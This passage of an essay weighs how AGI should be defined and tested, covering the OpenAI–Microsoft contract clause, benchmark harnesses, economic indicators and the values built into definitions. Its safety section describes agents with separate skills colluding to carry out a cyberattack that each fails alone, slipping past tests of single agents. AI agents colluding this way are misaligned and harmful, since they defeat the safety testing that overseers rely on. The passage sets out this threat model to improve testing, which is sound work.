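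Without the word AGI, the two sides still disagree about questions like these:

- How well do test scores predict what a model will do in situations unlike its training?
- Can an agent finish a long job in an open environment, and notice its own mistakes, without a person?
- Can an agent that keeps notes improve over a year as a new employee would, or do its weights have to change?
- What can a group of agents do that one of them couldn't do with the same computing power?
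- Is one general model a better route to broad ability than a collection of specialised parts?

The last of these divides Brockman from Marcus. R&D World reports that Brockman said in the spring that speech, images and text were "all kind of one model" with small adjustments. Marcus thinks the mind has parts that work in different ways. He prefers specialised programs such as AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structure of proteins, and wonders whether AGI is the right goal for now.

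Todd recommends dropping the word "AGI" in everyday use too. He likes the milestones of AI Futures, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*. One of them, the "Automated Coder", is an AI that can replace all the software engineers on a project to build AGI. This milestone is clearer than AGI because its definition specifies what work the AI would do and whom it would replace. Todd admits that such terms are less catchy.

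### When the word was worth money

Chalmers's advice doesn't work when something important depends on the word. He mentions the Monty Python sketch in which a man pays five pounds for an argument and complains that he is getting mere contradiction. The two men disagree about a word, but they have to settle its meaning to know whether the customer got what he paid for. OpenAI and Microsoft were in the same position with the word "AGI" for nearly seven years.

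When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the idea through the companies' later statements. OpenAI later explained that its nonprofit's board would decide when it had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences wouldn't cover such a system. The board would therefore apply OpenAI's own definition, and Microsoft would lose valuable rights if the board decided that OpenAI had attained AGI.

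The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague for its contract with Microsoft. In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a more concrete test the year before. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it is a strange substitute. A narrow system might earn $100 billion if it were useful enough, and a generally intelligent one might earn much less if rivals sold something similar cheaply. The test also concerned potential profits, so someone would still have had to judge whether the systems could earn that much.

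The companies revised the process in October 2025, as Microsoft (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. The announcement didn't name the experts or the definition they would use. In February 2026 the companies said jointly that the contract's definition and process hadn't changed. Two months later they removed the main reasons for needing either. The terms announced by Microsoft (2026) in *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* differ as follows:

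| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, including models made after AGI | Until 2032 |
| Exclusive rights for Microsoft | Until AGI | The licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Until 2030, up to a maximum total |
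| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", a phrase that also appears in OpenAI's version of the announcement. Willison takes it to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. That is very likely right, since Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention AGI and Brockman said in September that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract.

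The timing made Brockman's personal verdict on Astra much less consequential. Under the October terms, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have gone to the panel, and the payments would have ended if the panel confirmed it. Both companies would therefore have had a financial interest in how the experts defined AGI. They avoided this by using dates, which is sensible in a contract because people can agree on when 2030 arrives without agreeing on a theory of intelligence.

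### Which test for which purpose?

An employer deciding whether to use an agent should test it on the company's own jobs, in the harness the company would buy, and compare it with an employee using the usual software. The test should also count the time people spend helping the agent. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but only with him "babysitting it for three hours". A benchmark that checked only the playlists would score this as a complete success.

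A researcher comparing models needs identical conditions, so a minimal harness is better, but a single score doesn't show how a model performs under other conditions. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) compares this to biology, where the same genes can produce a tall plant in one soil and a short one in another, so biologists describe height with a curve instead of a single number. The article suggests doing the same for a model by measuring what it can do without memory, with memory, with search and with the ability to run code. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores would be two points on such a curve.

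Economic forecasters care about growth, whether it comes from one model or thousands of specialised ones. Halperin would look at real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of growth should add about one point to real rates, so an economy heading for 10% growth should have real rates near 10%. Rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, and he attributes some of this to spending on AI infrastructure. But he also cites a finding by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi that yields on long-term US government bonds fell slightly, on average, around major model releases. Halperin thinks this suggests that investors were disappointed.

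Interest rates are a good measure of what investors expect, but investors can be wrong. Rates would also stay low if AGI existed but the law kept companies from using it. They are therefore poor evidence about whether AGI exists, although this limitation may not matter to a finance minister.

A government worried about depending on AI needs yet another measure. Huxiu points out that a hospital or bank could become unable to operate without AI that has never passed any test of AGI, as staff lose old skills and managers drop manual procedures. One could measure this dependence by turning the AI off for a day and seeing what stops working.

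### Why safety tests need larger units

Safety testers usually hope to find that a system can't do dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a power company's computers. An agent or group passes if it can do none of these tasks. An agent's pass doesn't show that a group containing it would also pass, because the group can usually do more.

Suppose an attack requires finding a flaw in software, writing a program to exploit it, and persuading an employee to run the program. Three agents each have a different one of these skills. A tester who asks each agent to carry out the whole attack will see three failures and might conclude that all three are safe. But if the agents can find each other and divide the work, they can carry out the attack together.

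Tomašev and colleagues point out that groups of agents can also cause harm by colluding or failing to coordinate, and that nobody could have predicted this harm from tests of the individual members. Afterwards it may be hard to say who was responsible, which they call the "problem of many hands". They propose several layers of protection in case one fails: rules for the markets in which agents trade, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. They would also keep these markets separate from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure.

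Testing every possible group is impossible. A hundred different agents form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and varying their tools adds more combinations. Testers have to choose the groups most likely to form or most likely to be dangerous, and watch for the rest after release. Tests of single models are still worth doing, because a model that is dangerous alone will usually be dangerous in a group.

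Even a single model's test results can change when its configuration does. Huxiu reports that in August OpenAI found a difference between the GPT-Live configuration it had tested for safety and the one it released. When OpenAI repeated the tests, some results changed by a statistically significant amount.

The best way to show that AI has an ability is to test the smallest unit that might have it, since a success there can't be due to hidden help. To show that AI lacks an ability, testers should use the largest unit they can. Companies have a financial incentive to do the opposite, testing larger units when they announce AGI and smaller ones when they vouch for the safety of their models.

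### Choosing a definition is choosing values

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that people who define AGI are also deciding what is worth building. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. When we call someone healthy, for example, we describe the state of her body and judge that state to be good. Similarly, people who define AGI pick out some abilities and imply that these are the important ones.

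Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' clearest example is OpenAI's charter. They object, much as Rebecca Johnson does, that it treats work without economic value as less important. They also criticise Morris and colleagues' "Levels of AGI" for leaving out physical tasks without explaining why. Morris and colleagues wanted a measurable definition, but a physical task such as making coffee is no harder to measure than many mental ones. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't object to such choices as long as people make them openly. They want the people AI will affect to have a say, and they expect several definitions to coexist.

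The word also changes how people react. Todd worries that calling today's systems AGI will make people complacent, because they will see that the economy has barely changed and conclude that AGI doesn't matter much. According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues have the opposite worry, that some people deny AGI exists because the idea frightens them. Each side therefore has a reason to prefer its own usage, whether or not it fits the evidence. Chalmers makes a similar point about "torture" and "terrorism", where people's attitudes to an act can depend on whether the word applies.

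Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right that no measurement can determine which abilities matter most. Values help to choose the tasks in R(H), but what a system can do is a question of fact. A bank and a nurses' union could reasonably want different tasks on the list, but if an agent tried to comfort a patient and made her cry, both would have to accept the same result.
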